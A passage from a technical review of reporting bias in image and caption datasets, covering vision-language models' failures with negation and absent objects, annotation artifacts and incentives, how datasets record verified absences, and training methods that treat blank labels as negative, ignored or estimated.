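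The researchers then compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. Errors on ordinary image classification fell steeply as models and data grew. The error rate on negation stayed at around 87%, and performance on position and time did not improve. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding web captions translated from other languages raised one model's negation score from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below chance, and lowered its other three scores. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends can break at much larger scales.

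This evidence is correlational. Molmo's training data has more negation than LLaVA's, and Molmo did better on the test, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training data for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude, so those models' scores can't support a claim about that data.

*Bi-MCQ* (2026) disputes that the shortage of data is the main cause. Other researchers had added captions with negation to the training data of CLIP-style models, and the models still did poorly, so the fault may lie in how these models compare pictures with text. CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a batch for each picture. Kamath and colleagues note that a negation usually comes after the most striking content, which is enough to identify the picture, so the model can ignore the rest of the caption. If so, adding a few more negations would not help unless the batch also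 contained a caption that differed only in the negation.

The one experiment that changed the training data concerned counting. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large dataset with their own instructions, so they imitated one by mixing 9,000 counting questions from an existing dataset with about 17,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. In this mixture, 39% of the examples involved counting, the same share as in the captions written under their instructions. Further training on the mixture raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 test pictures. This suggests that a larger share of counting examples helps somewhat, but counting was also the skill that had improved with scale. The researchers showed that instructions can make people write about absences,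 but they did not run this experiment for negation, so they have not shown that models learn from what those people write.

### Negation in current models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much better in most respects, but studies from the fall of 2026 still find that some misread the word "not" and some fail to notice that something is missing from a picture.

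Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted a negation into questions with known answers, as in "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" If the shirt is blue, any other color is correct. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly repeated that answer. On two sets of questions about pictures, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 26% and 31% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 39% and 43%. People rarely ask such questions, and a model might read the "not" as a typo, so these rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. The open models they tested repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

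They also trained one open model, Gemma 3 12B, on text-only negated questions about facts. On five other question sets, two of which use pictures, the average share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%. Training can evidently reduce this kind of failure a great deal without new captions about what a picture lacks.

A better prompt partly fixes the problem in some models. NegVQA is a set of negated questions about pictures. Each question has two answer choices, according to *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026), so guessing gives 50%. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested three recent open models of about 8 billion parameters on NegVQA, which scored 65.1%, 70.6% and 73.2%. The researchers then gave each model a few questions with the same structure, such as "Which X is not Y?", and had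 it write one sentence of advice on how to answer them. With that advice in the prompt, the scores rose to 79.1%, 75.5% and 76.3%. The models must have extracted enough information from some of the pictures to answer questions they had first got wrong.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested whether models detect an absence when the question contains no negation. They took 452 real photographs and removed an essential part from each, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Nine models released in 2026 answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original photographs but for only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70.1%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%. Three people reached 98%, but that figure is an upper limit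 because their answers also determined which pictures the researchers re-edited.

After each model answered, the researchers gave it a report that a separate detector had not found the part, and asked it to reconsider. Depending on the model, 44% to 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

The pattern resembles the empty cell in the surfboard table, because photographs of bicycles without handlebars are rare and few captions would mention the missing part. But Luo and colleagues did not examine any training data, so this explanation is only plausible. They found that one open model's internal activity distinguished edited from original pictures better than its answers did. The model may detect the missing part but still give the usual answer, or it may be detecting traces of the editing.

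### Contradictions on request

If general descriptions leave out negatives, a project can require annotators to write some. Annotators did this on a large scale for SNLI, the dataset mentioned earlier in which "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in sentences that follow from another sentence. They read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Given the caption and a new sentence, a model then has to classify the sentence as one of the three kinds.

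The label can often be guessed from the new sentence alone, even though the design appears to correct reporting bias by giving every caption a false sentence, balancing the labels almost perfectly, and leaving no label blank. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that a simple word-counting classifier could identify the label 67% of the time without the caption, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset built the same way from more varied texts, the classifier was right 52% to 54% of the time.

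Workers found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. For contradictions, they could use "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a caption. Many captions describe dogs, which probably explains why workers wrote about cats. Words such as "nobody" and "no" also signal a contradiction. For a sentence that might be true, workers added a purpose or a cause. For one that had to be true, they often deleted words or replaced a specific word with a general one. No single habit dominated, and even the words that most strongly indicate a contradiction each appear in no more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

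The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. They included one worked example, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Label | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Definitely true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Definitely not true | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

"Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the five words most typical of true sentences in the dataset. The second example states a purpose, and stating a purpose became typical of sentences that might be true. Gururangan and colleagues infer from this close match that the examples influenced what annotators wrote, but they did not test a different example.

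These habits entangle a word with a label much as the beach photographs entangle surfboards with the sea. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether their classifier got a sentence right without the caption. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the sentences the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong.

Deleting the easy sentences afterward doesn't solve the problem. If a team removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then appear mostly in the other two groups and predict those instead. Someone would need to write true sentences that contain "sleeping" and "no" for the dataset.

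### Four other ways to ask

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent such habits by changing the task. They repeated the MultiNLI procedure with sentences from Wikipedia and compared it with four variants. Nineteen professional annotators produced 8,500 examples under each procedure. The third column of the table shows how often a model could identify the label from the new sentence alone, so lower is better. For the last column, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks, and averaged its scores on those tasks.

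| Protocol | What annotators did | Label from new sentence alone | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wrote three sentences in empty boxes | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | Did the same for a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit the original | Edited three copies of the given sentence | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edit another | Edited three copies of a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Contrast | Wrote sentences true, or false, of one text but not of a similar one | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 |

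Having annotators edit a copy of the original sentence worked best against words that give away the label. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 sentences with "never" were contradictions. With editing, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no equally strong link replaced it. This makes sense because an annotator who changes "promote" to "demote" in a long sentence leaves the other words the same, whatever the label.

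The contrast protocol is the closest of the four to writing contrast cases, but it did less well. It produced only two labels, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The words "only", "never" and "no" still pointed strongly to a contradiction. The protocol also yielded fewer examples per minute, since annotators wrote two sentences per text instead of three. The editing protocols, which Bowman and colleagues had expected to save time, took about as long as the baseline.

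All four variants gave worse results than the baseline on the other tasks, although still better than the 67.3 that RoBERTa reached without any of this data. The ranking was the same with a second language model, but the gaps were smaller, at 0.4 to 1.4 points. The order of the work does not explain the result, because the annotators worked through the protocols one after another and received feedback throughout, which should have favored the later variants over the baseline. The baseline also beat the three variants with all three labels on an expert-written test of the same kind of reasoning.

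Bowman and colleagues suspect that an empty box leads people to write more varied sentences, and that this variety helps training more than the giveaway words hurt it. They suggest that the variants may be more useful for building test sets. However, they measured general language ability in their training experiments and did not check whether a model had learned to distinguish any particular pair of concepts.

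## Paying annotators and choosing the answer format

A team that asks annotators specifically about surfboards will get verified negatives, but each answer takes time. How carefully annotators answer depends partly on what the project pays for and how they enter their answers.

### What pay per item rewards

Confirming that something is present is usually faster than confirming that it is absent. An annotator looking for a surfboard can stop after finding one, but has to search the whole picture before answering "no". Suppose a project pays 2 cents per label, and that typing "sea" takes 2 seconds while confirming that there is no surfboard takes 10. An annotator then earns $36 an hour for obvious labels and $7.20 an hour for careful negatives.

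Real prices can favor positive labels too. For Visual Genome, Krishna and colleagues collected some question-answer pairs about whole pictures and others about single regions. For the region pairs, workers started from an existing description such as "yellow fire hydrant" and wrote "What color is the fire hydrant?" with the answer "Yellow". About twenty region pairs cost as much as eight whole-picture pairs, so a fixed budget buys about two and a half times as many, but each one starts from something an earlier worker had noticed.

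In some tasks, the negative answer is the quicker one to give. Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and Artzi (2023), in *A Joint Study of Phrase Grounding and Task Performance*, had 121 workers match phrases from written directions to parts of New York street scenes. Workers drew a box around everything a phrase referred to, or no box if it referred to nothing they could mark. The work cost $16,645 for about 146,000 phrases, or 11 cents each. A fixed bonus per phrase would encourage false negatives in such a task, because an empty answer would earn as much as three careful boxes and take less time.

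Experimental evidence suggests that people avoid the answer that makes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check values that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged and whether they could earn a bonus for good performance. People who had to make corrections accepted more wrong values. The bonus had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues also review earlier studies of pay, which had mixed results. Performance-based pay increased engagement in some studies but made no difference in others, and higher fixed pay did not reliably improve labels.

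These findings make it plausible that paying per item reduces the number of negatives, but they don't measure it, because Beck and colleagues counted errors and corrections rather than verified negatives or contrast cases. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to be paid per label, per hour or per confirmed absence, give every group the same pictures, and count the correct negatives from each group.

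Pay is also unlikely to be the main reason captions lack negation. Kamath and colleagues paid by the hour, and people who followed COCO's instructions still hardly ever mentioned that something was absent.

### The price of checking everything

LVIS, one of the datasets with confirmed absences, has 100,170 training pictures and 1,203 categories. Checking every category in every picture would take about 120 million yes-or-no judgments, which would cost $1.2 million at an illustrative one cent each. At $15 an hour, one cent pays for 2.4 seconds of work, which is little time to find a small object. Having three people answer each question would triple the cost.

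Nearly all of the answers would be "no". Visual Genome has an average of 21 labeled objects per picture. Even if every LVIS picture showed 21 different categories, 98% of the answers would be "no", and most would be uninformative, such as confirming that a kitchen has no surfboard. At the same rate, the surfboard team could check its 40 pictures of empty sea for 40 cents. Datasets that confirm absences therefore usually check only selected categories in each picture.

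### Points for agreement

Some projects reward people for agreeing with each other, which affects what they write. The best-known example is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers see the same picture and type words until both have typed the same one. That word becomes a label, both players score points, and the next picture appears. They have two and a half minutes for 15 pictures. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels.

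Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, worked out what a player who wants points should type. In their model, every picture has a set of relevant words, some more common in English than others. Each player makes two choices:

1. How much effort to make. With low effort, a player thinks only of the more common words. With high effort, any relevant word may come to mind.
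2. In what order to type the words that came to mind.

Every match earns the same points, so under time pressure players care only about matching early. If nine out of ten partners would think of "sea" for a beach photograph, and one in ten would think of "leash", the cord that ties a board to a surfer's ankle, it makes sense to type "sea" first. Jain and Parkes proved that low effort, with the most common words first, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If both players type common words first, low effort is the best choice even against a high-effort partner. The model includes no penalty for effort, so this result doesn't depend on players being lazy.

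They then changed the incentives so that rarer words earned more and speed no longer mattered. Typing common words first became a losing strategy. If the points rise by a fixed amount from each word to the next rarer one, and word frequencies resemble those of English, high effort with the rarest words first is an equilibrium. But a low-effort equilibrium remains, in which both players think only of common words and type the rarest of those first. The new scoring therefore doesn't guarantee effort, though it makes effort worthwhile if the partner also makes an effort.

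The game's taboo words were already a partial remedy. Once a pair agrees on a word, later pairs see it next to the picture and may not use it, its singular or plural, or any phrase containing it. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced this rule because the first labels were often very general, such as "man" or "picture", and they wanted more specific and varied ones. Pictures with more taboo words also earn more points per match (von Ahn, 2006, *Games with a Purpose*). Because this bonus depends on the picture and not on the word, the best guess is still the most common word allowed.

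Taboo words force players to add new labels, but the new ones are often predictable. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out that many labels could be deduced from those a picture already has. Jain and Parkes recount that Weber's team wrote a program that guessed the next label from the taboo words alone. On pictures with at least one taboo word, it agreed with a human player 81% of the time. The data came from Google's version of the game, which gave more points for more descriptive words, but apparently not enough to stop players from entering predictable ones.

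Showing the taboo words may itself make the labels less varied. In *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) had 20 people play with visible taboo words and 20 with hidden ones, which the game revealed only if a player typed them. Bodoff and Vaknin then rated how closely the labels for each picture were related in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.24 with visible taboo words and 0.17 with hidden ones. Players may have had the visible words on their minds or used them as a hint about what their partner would type. The experiment used only 15 pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

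None of these changes produces a negative label. The game accepts guesses of up to 13 characters, so "no surfboard" would fit, but a player has no reason to expect a stranger to name the same missing object. Taboo words make blank labels a little more informative. A picture leaves the game when pairs keep passing on it, and if nobody has matched a word by then, the thing it names is more likely to be absent from the picture than if nobody matched it in the first round.

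### Ticking boxes or answering yes and no

A team that knows which concepts it cares about can list them and have annotators either tick all that apply or answer "yes" or "no" for each one. Ticking is faster, but it leaves the unticked concepts unlabeled. An explicit "no" gives the team a verified negative, provided the annotator checked for that concept.

In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) asked students at Washington State University about such things as the sports they followed and the campus services they used. They randomly assigned students either to tick the options that applied or to answer yes or no to each one. Across 16 comparisons, students selected an average of 4.1 options by ticking and 5.0 by answering yes or no. Answering yes or no took two and a half times as long on average.

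The extra time seems to have gone into reading the options. Students who took longer than average over the tick lists marked 5.6 options, while faster students marked 3.7. The faster students were also more likely to tick options near the top of the list, which suggests that many stopped reading before the end. Smyth and colleagues therefore warn against reading an empty box as "does not apply".

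More "yes" answers are not necessarily more accurate, because some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) tried to avoid this problem by asking 4,581 American adults about unpleasant experiences, which they assumed people are more likely to hide than to invent. All 12 items got more "yes" answers when respondents answered yes or no to each one than when they ticked boxes in a list, by an average of 8 percentage points. In the yes-or-no format, 52% reported that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% of those who ticked boxes. Lau and Kennedy conclude that the yes-or-no format is more accurate, and their employer, the Pew Research Center, now uses it whenever possible. They had no records to check the answers against, so their conclusion depends on that assumption.

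That assumption doesn't hold for labeling pictures, where annotators have nothing embarrassing to hide. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite problem with ImageNet, where workers who judged one class at a time accepted too many classes. Separate questions probably help most when concepts are easy to tell apart, such as surfboards and the sea, and less when they are easily confused, such as whippets and greyhounds.

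In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested answer formats by randomly assigning 917 annotators to five versions of a labeling task. In each version, three people labeled each of 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could be both. The table shows how often annotators applied each label.

| Format | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
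| Tick one, both or "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Tick boxes gave the lowest rate for each label, as in the surveys. Kern and colleagues suspect that some annotators ticked one box and moved on. If so, a tweet that was both hateful and offensive got only one of the labels, and the data made the two concepts look more separate than they are. But the hate speech box always came first, and seeing both options together may have led annotators to look too hard for a difference between them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

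The format also affected the models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, on the labels from each format and tested each copy on labels from all five formats combined. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. For offensive language, the model trained on ticked labels scored 77.2%, while the others scored 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, it scored 69.0%, within the others' range of 68.1% to 70.4%. Kern and colleagues do not name a best format, since nobody knows the correct label for many of these tweets.

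### When the "no" is wrong

Annotators who are required to answer a question may not have an answer. When Smyth and colleagues added "neutral" to a yes-or-no question about being a sports fan, most of the people who chose it would otherwise have answered "no". A labeling project can avoid some of these false negatives by letting annotators answer "can't tell", as Visual Dialog did.

Fatigue may also cause annotators to miss cases. In the two versions of the tweet task where annotators went through all the tweets twice, once for hate speech and once for offensive language, they found less of whichever they looked for second. Offensive language fell from 59.0% to 54.4% when it came second, and hate speech from 33.5% to 31.8%. Kern and colleagues consider fatigue a likely cause of poorer labels in the second half, but did not test for it.

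People tend to miss a larger share of rare objects than of common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Suppose the surfboard team collects 10,000 street scenes, 100 of which show a board on a car roof, and the annotators miss 30 of those boards. They will have answered "no" for 9,930 pictures, and 99.7% of those answers will be correct. If the team rechecks 200 of these "no" answers at random, it will more likely than not find no mistakes.

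Those 30 mistakes could do more damage than 30 blank labels. The training code skips blanks, but it treats a false "no" as evidence that a board on a car roof is not a surfboard. This pushes the model toward counting a board only when there is water around it, which the team collected the street scenes to prevent. A more sensitive check is to mix in pictures that the team already knows contain boards. Annotators who miss 30% of boards would get about 15 out of 50 such pictures wrong.

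## Recording absence and training on blank labels

A mistaken "no" can do more harm than a blank label, but training code can treat the two differently only if the dataset keeps them apart. A team has roughly four options:

| What the team stores | Judgments needed | What a missing entry means |
|---|---|---|
| Only what is present | None beyond the positive labels | Absent, unnoticed, not worth mentioning or never asked about |
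| "Present" or "absent" for every concept | One for every concept in every picture | No entry is missing |
| "Present", "absent" or blank | One per recorded label | Nobody checked |
| Each annotator's vote, including "can't tell" | Several per recorded label | Nobody checked |

Checking every concept in every picture usually costs too much, so a team has to choose which absences to check. LVIS, Open Images and VAW each do this differently.

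### LVIS: random pictures for each category

*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) is a collection of small datasets, one per category. The surfboard category, for example, has a positive set, in which annotators outlined the surfboards, and a negative set of pictures without any. The scoring program ignores a detector's surfboard predictions on all other pictures, because nobody has checked whether they are right.

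To build a negative set, the researchers drew random pictures from outside the positive set and asked up to five people whether the category appeared. They rejected a picture if anyone said "yes". They stopped when the negative set reached 1% of the dataset.

The strict rule keeps false negatives out, but it probably also removes some of the most useful pictures. If one person in five mistakes a paddleboard for a surfboard, the rule excludes the picture, even though it would have made a good contrast case. Random sampling also favors easy negatives. In the surfboard collection, 100 random pictures without a board would include about eight empty seas, and the rest would be streets and kitchens.

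### Open Images: checking what a classifier proposes

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 9.2 million Flickr photographs with 19,794 classes. An annotator can't remember that many classes, so classifiers proposed labels and people checked whether each proposed class was in the picture. For the training pictures, this produced 13,444,569 positive labels and 14,449,720 negative ones, with an average of about 2.6 negatives for each picture that had any verified label.

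For the validation and test pictures, annotators checked every class that one classifier had scored above 0.5. Each negative is therefore a false positive from that classifier, which makes it more informative than a random negative. For example, if the classifier scores "surfboard" above 0.5 for a picture of an empty sea, the annotator's "no" provides the negative label that the surfboard team was missing.

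When people verify only the labels a classifier proposes, they never record a negative for a class the classifier scores low. For a picture of a surfboard on a car roof, the useful negative is "no sea". A classifier that correctly gives "sea" a low score won't propose it, so nobody records that it is absent. If the classifier relies on water to detect surfboards, it won't propose "surfboard" either, and the picture will also be missing from the positives. Two experts searched 100 random pictures for anything from a list of 600 object classes and found that the verified labels covered only 43% of the classes present. Leaving out objects that were tiny or mostly hidden raised the figure to 59%.

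The researchers reduced this problem in the training set. They used dozens of classifiers, grouped the pictures by score for each class, and had annotators check a few from every group, including the low-scoring ones. Annotators can then record "no sea" for a picture of a board on a car roof, but only if that picture is in the sample. Proposing labels can't help with a class that isn't on the list or a picture that isn't in the collection.

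Kuznetsova and colleagues also trained a classifier without the verified negatives, treating a label as negative whenever people had not confirmed it. When they used a large share of the labels, the classifier trained with verified negatives was significantly better.

### VAW: adding negatives to Visual Genome

Visual Genome records an object's attributes only if somebody happened to write them down. Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, created VAW to add the missing negatives. They started from VGPhraseCut and GQA, two datasets that clean up Visual Genome's labels, and settled on 620 attributes for 260,895 objects. They collected the labels in three steps:

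| Step | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Take labels from VGPhraseCut and GQA | 220,049 | 21,799 |
| Collect at least 50 labels for each attribute-object pair | 156,690 | 455,151 |
| Collect more labels for rare attributes | 16,239 | 57,751 |
| Total | 392,978 | 534,701 |

The negatives in the first row required no new annotation. VGPhraseCut contains phrases that single out objects in a picture, so if "red car" refers to only one car, the other cars in the picture are presumably not red.

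The second step supplied 85% of the negatives, and they are fairly good. Annotators judged whether particular cars were red, so a negative for "red car" shows a car that isn't red rather than an unrelated scene. But this step covered only attribute-object pairs with at least one positive example. If nobody had labeled a blue banana, annotators were not asked to look for one, and the pair stayed unlabeled. The third step filled some of these gaps by extending rare attributes to related objects, such as "playing" from children to men and women.

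Even after this work, more than 99% of the possible labels are blank. Pham and colleagues filled in another 5.9 million negatives by rule, such as labeling wet objects as not dry. These negatives raised their model's mean average precision (mAP) from 65.9 to 67.7. A model scores 100 if it ranks every example of a concept above every example without it. The rules apply only to attributes of the same type, such as two colors or two materials. They don't label whether a wooden table is brown, so they can't help a model separate "wooden" from "brown".

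### What training does with a blank

During training, a model adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty, called the loss. If the model gives a concept probability f, the usual loss is −log f when the label says "present" and −log(1 − f) when it says "absent". For a blank, there are three main options:

- Ignore it, so that the loss is zero.
- Count it as negative, so that the loss is −log(1 − f).
- Count it as a weak negative, so that the loss is −γ log(1 − f), with a weight γ between 0 and 1.

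Ignoring blank labels fails completely if all the recorded labels are positive, because the model can then reduce its loss to nearly zero by predicting "present" every time.

Suppose a model can't distinguish the pictures in some group, and 20% of them have a positive label while the rest are blank. If blanks count as negatives, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.2 for every picture in the group, however many of them really contain the concept. If the loss on blanks is given a weight of 0.1, the best prediction becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.71. Lowering the weight raises the model's estimate but provides no information about which blank pictures contain the concept.

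For the surfboard team, counting blank labels as negative would give the same result as verifying the 40 pictures of empty sea, because those pictures have no boards in them. But the team also lacks pictures of boards on dry land, and no way of handling blanks can make up for that.

### One positive label per picture

Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, tested an extreme case by taking fully labeled datasets, keeping one random positive label for each training picture and deleting the rest. The table gives the mAP of the resulting models on three of their four datasets. VOC has 20 object classes, COCO has 80, and CUB has 312 bird attributes.

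| Labels kept per picture | Treatment of blanks | VOC | COCO | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No blanks | 89.1 | 75.8 | 32.1 |
| One positive, all negatives | Ignored | 87.1 | 70.5 | 21.3 |
| One positive, one negative | Ignored | 83.2 | 59.7 | 17.9 |
| One positive | Negative | 85.1 | 64.1 | 19.1 |
| One positive | Weak negative | 86.5 | 64.8 | 20.3 |
| One positive | Negative, with softened labels | 86.7 | 66.9 | 17.9 |
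| One positive | Estimated during training | 87.9 | 66.3 | 15.0 |

Softened labels are 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, so a wrong negative does less damage. When the researchers also began by training only the network's last layer, this method reached 69.2 on COCO with one eightieth of the labels.

Counting blanks as negative works fairly well on COCO because a typical picture contains only a few of the 80 classes, so nearly all the assumed negatives are correct. It even beat labeling one true negative per picture and ignoring the blanks, presumably because one negative out of so many carries little information. Bird pictures have more than 30 attributes on average, so more of the blanks are actually positive. Weak negatives gave the best result there among the methods with a single positive label, but all of these methods did far worse than full labeling.

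Cole and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators don't pick a label at random. Many later methods change the loss or fill in blanks using the model's own predictions, according to the overview in *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025). *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the more realistic case in which each picture has a label only for its most prominent object. On COCO, the handbags labeled this way look systematically different from the unlabeled ones, so a model gets too little training on the less prominent handbags.

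In Jin and colleagues' method, a copy of the model from the previous round of training selects one unlabeled class per picture as a candidate. The method keeps the candidate if CLIP scores the picture as a close enough match for the class name. The examples it keeps help the model recognize less prominent objects, and Jin and colleagues report strong gains over earlier methods.

CLIP may not be an independent check, though. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that models like CLIP focus on the most iconic object in a picture. They reached an mAP of 36.9 on COCO, although 65.8 seemed possible given their accuracy on the top class. If both the model and CLIP associate surfboards with the sea, they could both detect a surfboard in a picture of the sea that has none.

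### Different treatment for different classes

In *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (2021), Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues compared ignoring blank labels with counting them as negative, and developed a method that combines the two. The table shows mean average precision (mAP), with one column that gives common classes more weight and one for the single class "person".

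| Treatment of blanks | Open Images | Open Images, weighted by class size | LVIS | "Person" in LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 85.4 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 99.8 |
| Negative | 85.4 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 97.2 |
| Selective | 86.7 | 93.6 | 78.6 | 99.8 |

Most LVIS categories are objects that rarely appear, so a blank nearly always means the object is absent. "Person" is an exception. LVIS takes its pictures from COCO, where more than half show a person, but only 1,928 LVIS pictures have the label. Open Images has many classes that are often present but rarely labeled. "Black", for example, is a confirmed label for only 1,688 of its 9 million training pictures, so counting the rest as negative must introduce an enormous number of errors.

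The selective method works as follows, with the settings used for Open Images:

1. Train a temporary model that ignores blanks.
2. Average its predictions over many pictures to estimate how common each class really is.
3. Train the final model, ignoring blanks for any class estimated to appear in more than 5% of pictures. In each picture, also ignore the 200 unlabeled classes that the model considers most likely.
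4. Count all other blanks as negative, but give verified negatives more influence.

The selection accounts for only part of the gain in the table, because the method also uses a better loss. With that loss, treating every blank as negative scored 86.3 on Open Images, and adding the selection raised the score by 0.4 points.

Whether to ignore blank labels or count them as negative also depends on how the labels went missing. Ignoring them worked better when Ben-Baruch and colleagues deleted COCO labels at random, but counting them as negative worked better when the team kept the same number of positives and negatives for every class. A likely reason is that about 96% of COCO's labels are negative, so random deletion leaves plenty of verified negatives. In general, ignoring blanks is the better choice if there are many verified negatives or if the concept is common but seldom labeled. Counting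 them as negative is better if the concept is rare and verified negatives are scarce.

*Exploiting weakly supervised visual patterns to learn from partial annotations* (Kundu, Bas and colleagues, 2020) instead uses image similarity to decide how to treat each blank. If a picture closely resembles others labeled "tennis racket", the method treats a blank for "tennis racket" as a probable positive. On a version of Open Images with 497 classes, this gave an mAP of 80.7, compared with 75.6 for ignoring blanks and 76.9 for counting them as negative. However, the method could make entanglement worse. A picture of an empty sea looks much like a surfing picture, so the method might treat its blank for "surfboard" as a probable positive, and an average over hundreds of classes would hardly reveal the error.

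### Estimating presence from mentions

Captions and tags contain hardly any negatives. A model that counts their blanks as negative learns to predict whether people would mention a thing, which is less likely than that the thing is there. Research on positive-unlabeled learning, where some examples have a positive label and the rest have none, offers a standard correction. For any picture,

p(mentioned) = p(mentioned if present) × p(present) + p(mentioned if absent) × p(absent).

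If people never mention things that are absent, the last term is zero. If they also mention whatever is present with the same probability c in every picture, then p(mentioned) = c × p(present), and therefore

p(present) = p(mentioned)/c.

The average caption mentions 2.7 of 8.04 main objects, or about 34% of them. If a model predicts a mention with probability 0.20, dividing by that share gives a probability of about 0.60 that the object is present. If the caption doesn't mention the object, the probability is still (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50, so the blank is only weak evidence that the object is absent.

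The formula breaks down for things that people nearly always mention. If the probability of a mention is 0.9, as it might be for an elephant, the formula gives a "probability" of about 2.7. A separate c for each concept would help, but the chance of a mention also varies between pictures of the same concept. It depends, for example, on salience, meaning how much the object stands out. Here is an invented example with two kinds of pictures:

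| | Beach, any board close up | Parking lot, any board far away |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a board | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of a mention if present | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a mention | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Estimated probability of a board | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The estimates put the two kinds of pictures in the wrong order. Changing c would not fix this, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

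An object's surroundings also affect whether people mention it. Suppose people mention 80% of surfboards in the sea but only 20% of those on car roofs, where they describe the car instead. A model trained on these mentions will score boards on roofs a quarter as high as boards in the sea, even if every board is clearly visible. The labels partly entangle surfboards with the sea, although the collection contains pictures of boards in both places.

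Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) write in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that c is seldom constant in practice. Their method needs a confidence score for each positive label. This could be the share of annotators who chose the label, which is a good reason to store individual votes. The method gives a labeled example more weight if it is clearly positive but of a kind that seldom gets a label. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities as long as they are in the right order. *PUe* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate each example's chance of getting a label.

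Without confidence scores, such estimates need further assumptions. A mention probability of 0.2 could mean that an object is certainly present and mentioned a fifth of the time, or that it is present a fifth of the time and always mentioned. Kumagai and colleagues note that existing methods for biased labels do much worse when their assumptions are wrong. Their own method can't fill an empty cell, because it still requires every kind of positive to have some chance of getting a label.

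### Learning presence and mention separately

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) lets the chance of a mention depend on the picture. For each concept, its network estimates the probability that the concept is present and the probability that people would mention it if it were present or absent. The network combines these as in the first equation above, and training compares the result with what people wrote. A blank label no longer has to lower the presence estimate, because training can instead lower the probability that people would mention the concept when it is present. For example, the model learned that captions are likely to mention a fence between a bear and a person, but not one at a soccer game.

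Mentions alone can't determine both outputs, so the result depends on where training starts. Misra and colleagues assumed for the first two rounds of training that people mention exactly what is present, then let the network adjust this assumption in the last two.

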